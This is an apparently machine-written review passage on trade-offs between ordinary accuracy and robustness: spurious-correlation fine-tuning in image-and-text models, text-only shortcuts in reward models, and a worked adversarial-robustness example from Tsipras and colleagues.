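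A trade-off can return in models that process both images and text when the fine-tuning data concentrate on misleading cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on mixes of ordinary image questions and questions with misleading correlations, varying the share of misleading questions from 0% to 100%. It then tested the models on ordinary questions and on kinds of misleading correlation absent from training. As the share rose, both models became more accurate on the new misleading questions and less accurate on the ordinary ones. Part of this loss may come from having fewer ordinary questions to train on. Adding misleading questions without removing ordinary ones would separate that effect from the effect of the misleading questions themselves.

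Shortcuts also affect reward models, which score the answers of other AI models and can guide their training. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models for images and text can learn to judge answers from the text alone. This works well on data like the training data but fails when the data shifts. A training method designed to counter the shortcut raised average accuracy across six shifted tests from 68.1% to 78.5%.

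The evidence from text alone is older but fits the same condition. Teney and colleagues cite a study of language models that included three tests of whether one sentence follows from another. On these tests, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data moved in opposite directions. The shifted data were chosen to defeat common shortcuts. In question answering, where the shifts were milder, the two accuracies rose together.

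### Adversarial robustness

Adversarial robustness concerns a different kind of shift, in which an attacker makes a small change to each input to cause an error. The change can depend on both the input and the model, so differences between training environments may not give any information about it.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) explains the trade-off with an example similar to this one. One strong feature is 1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. A hundred weak features each have variance 1 and an average of 0.3 in the direction of the label. A model that averages the weak features is 99.9% accurate, but an attacker who can change every feature by 0.6 can reverse their average direction and cut the accuracy to 0.1%. A model that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

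More data would not remove this trade-off, because the weak features help on ordinary inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show that accuracy on ordinary inputs can also fall because there is too little data. In their linear regression, one model is perfect on both ordinary and altered inputs, but adding correctly labelled altered inputs to a small training set can still increase the error on ordinary inputs. They prove that a method that also uses unlabelled data avoids this increase in the noiseless case.
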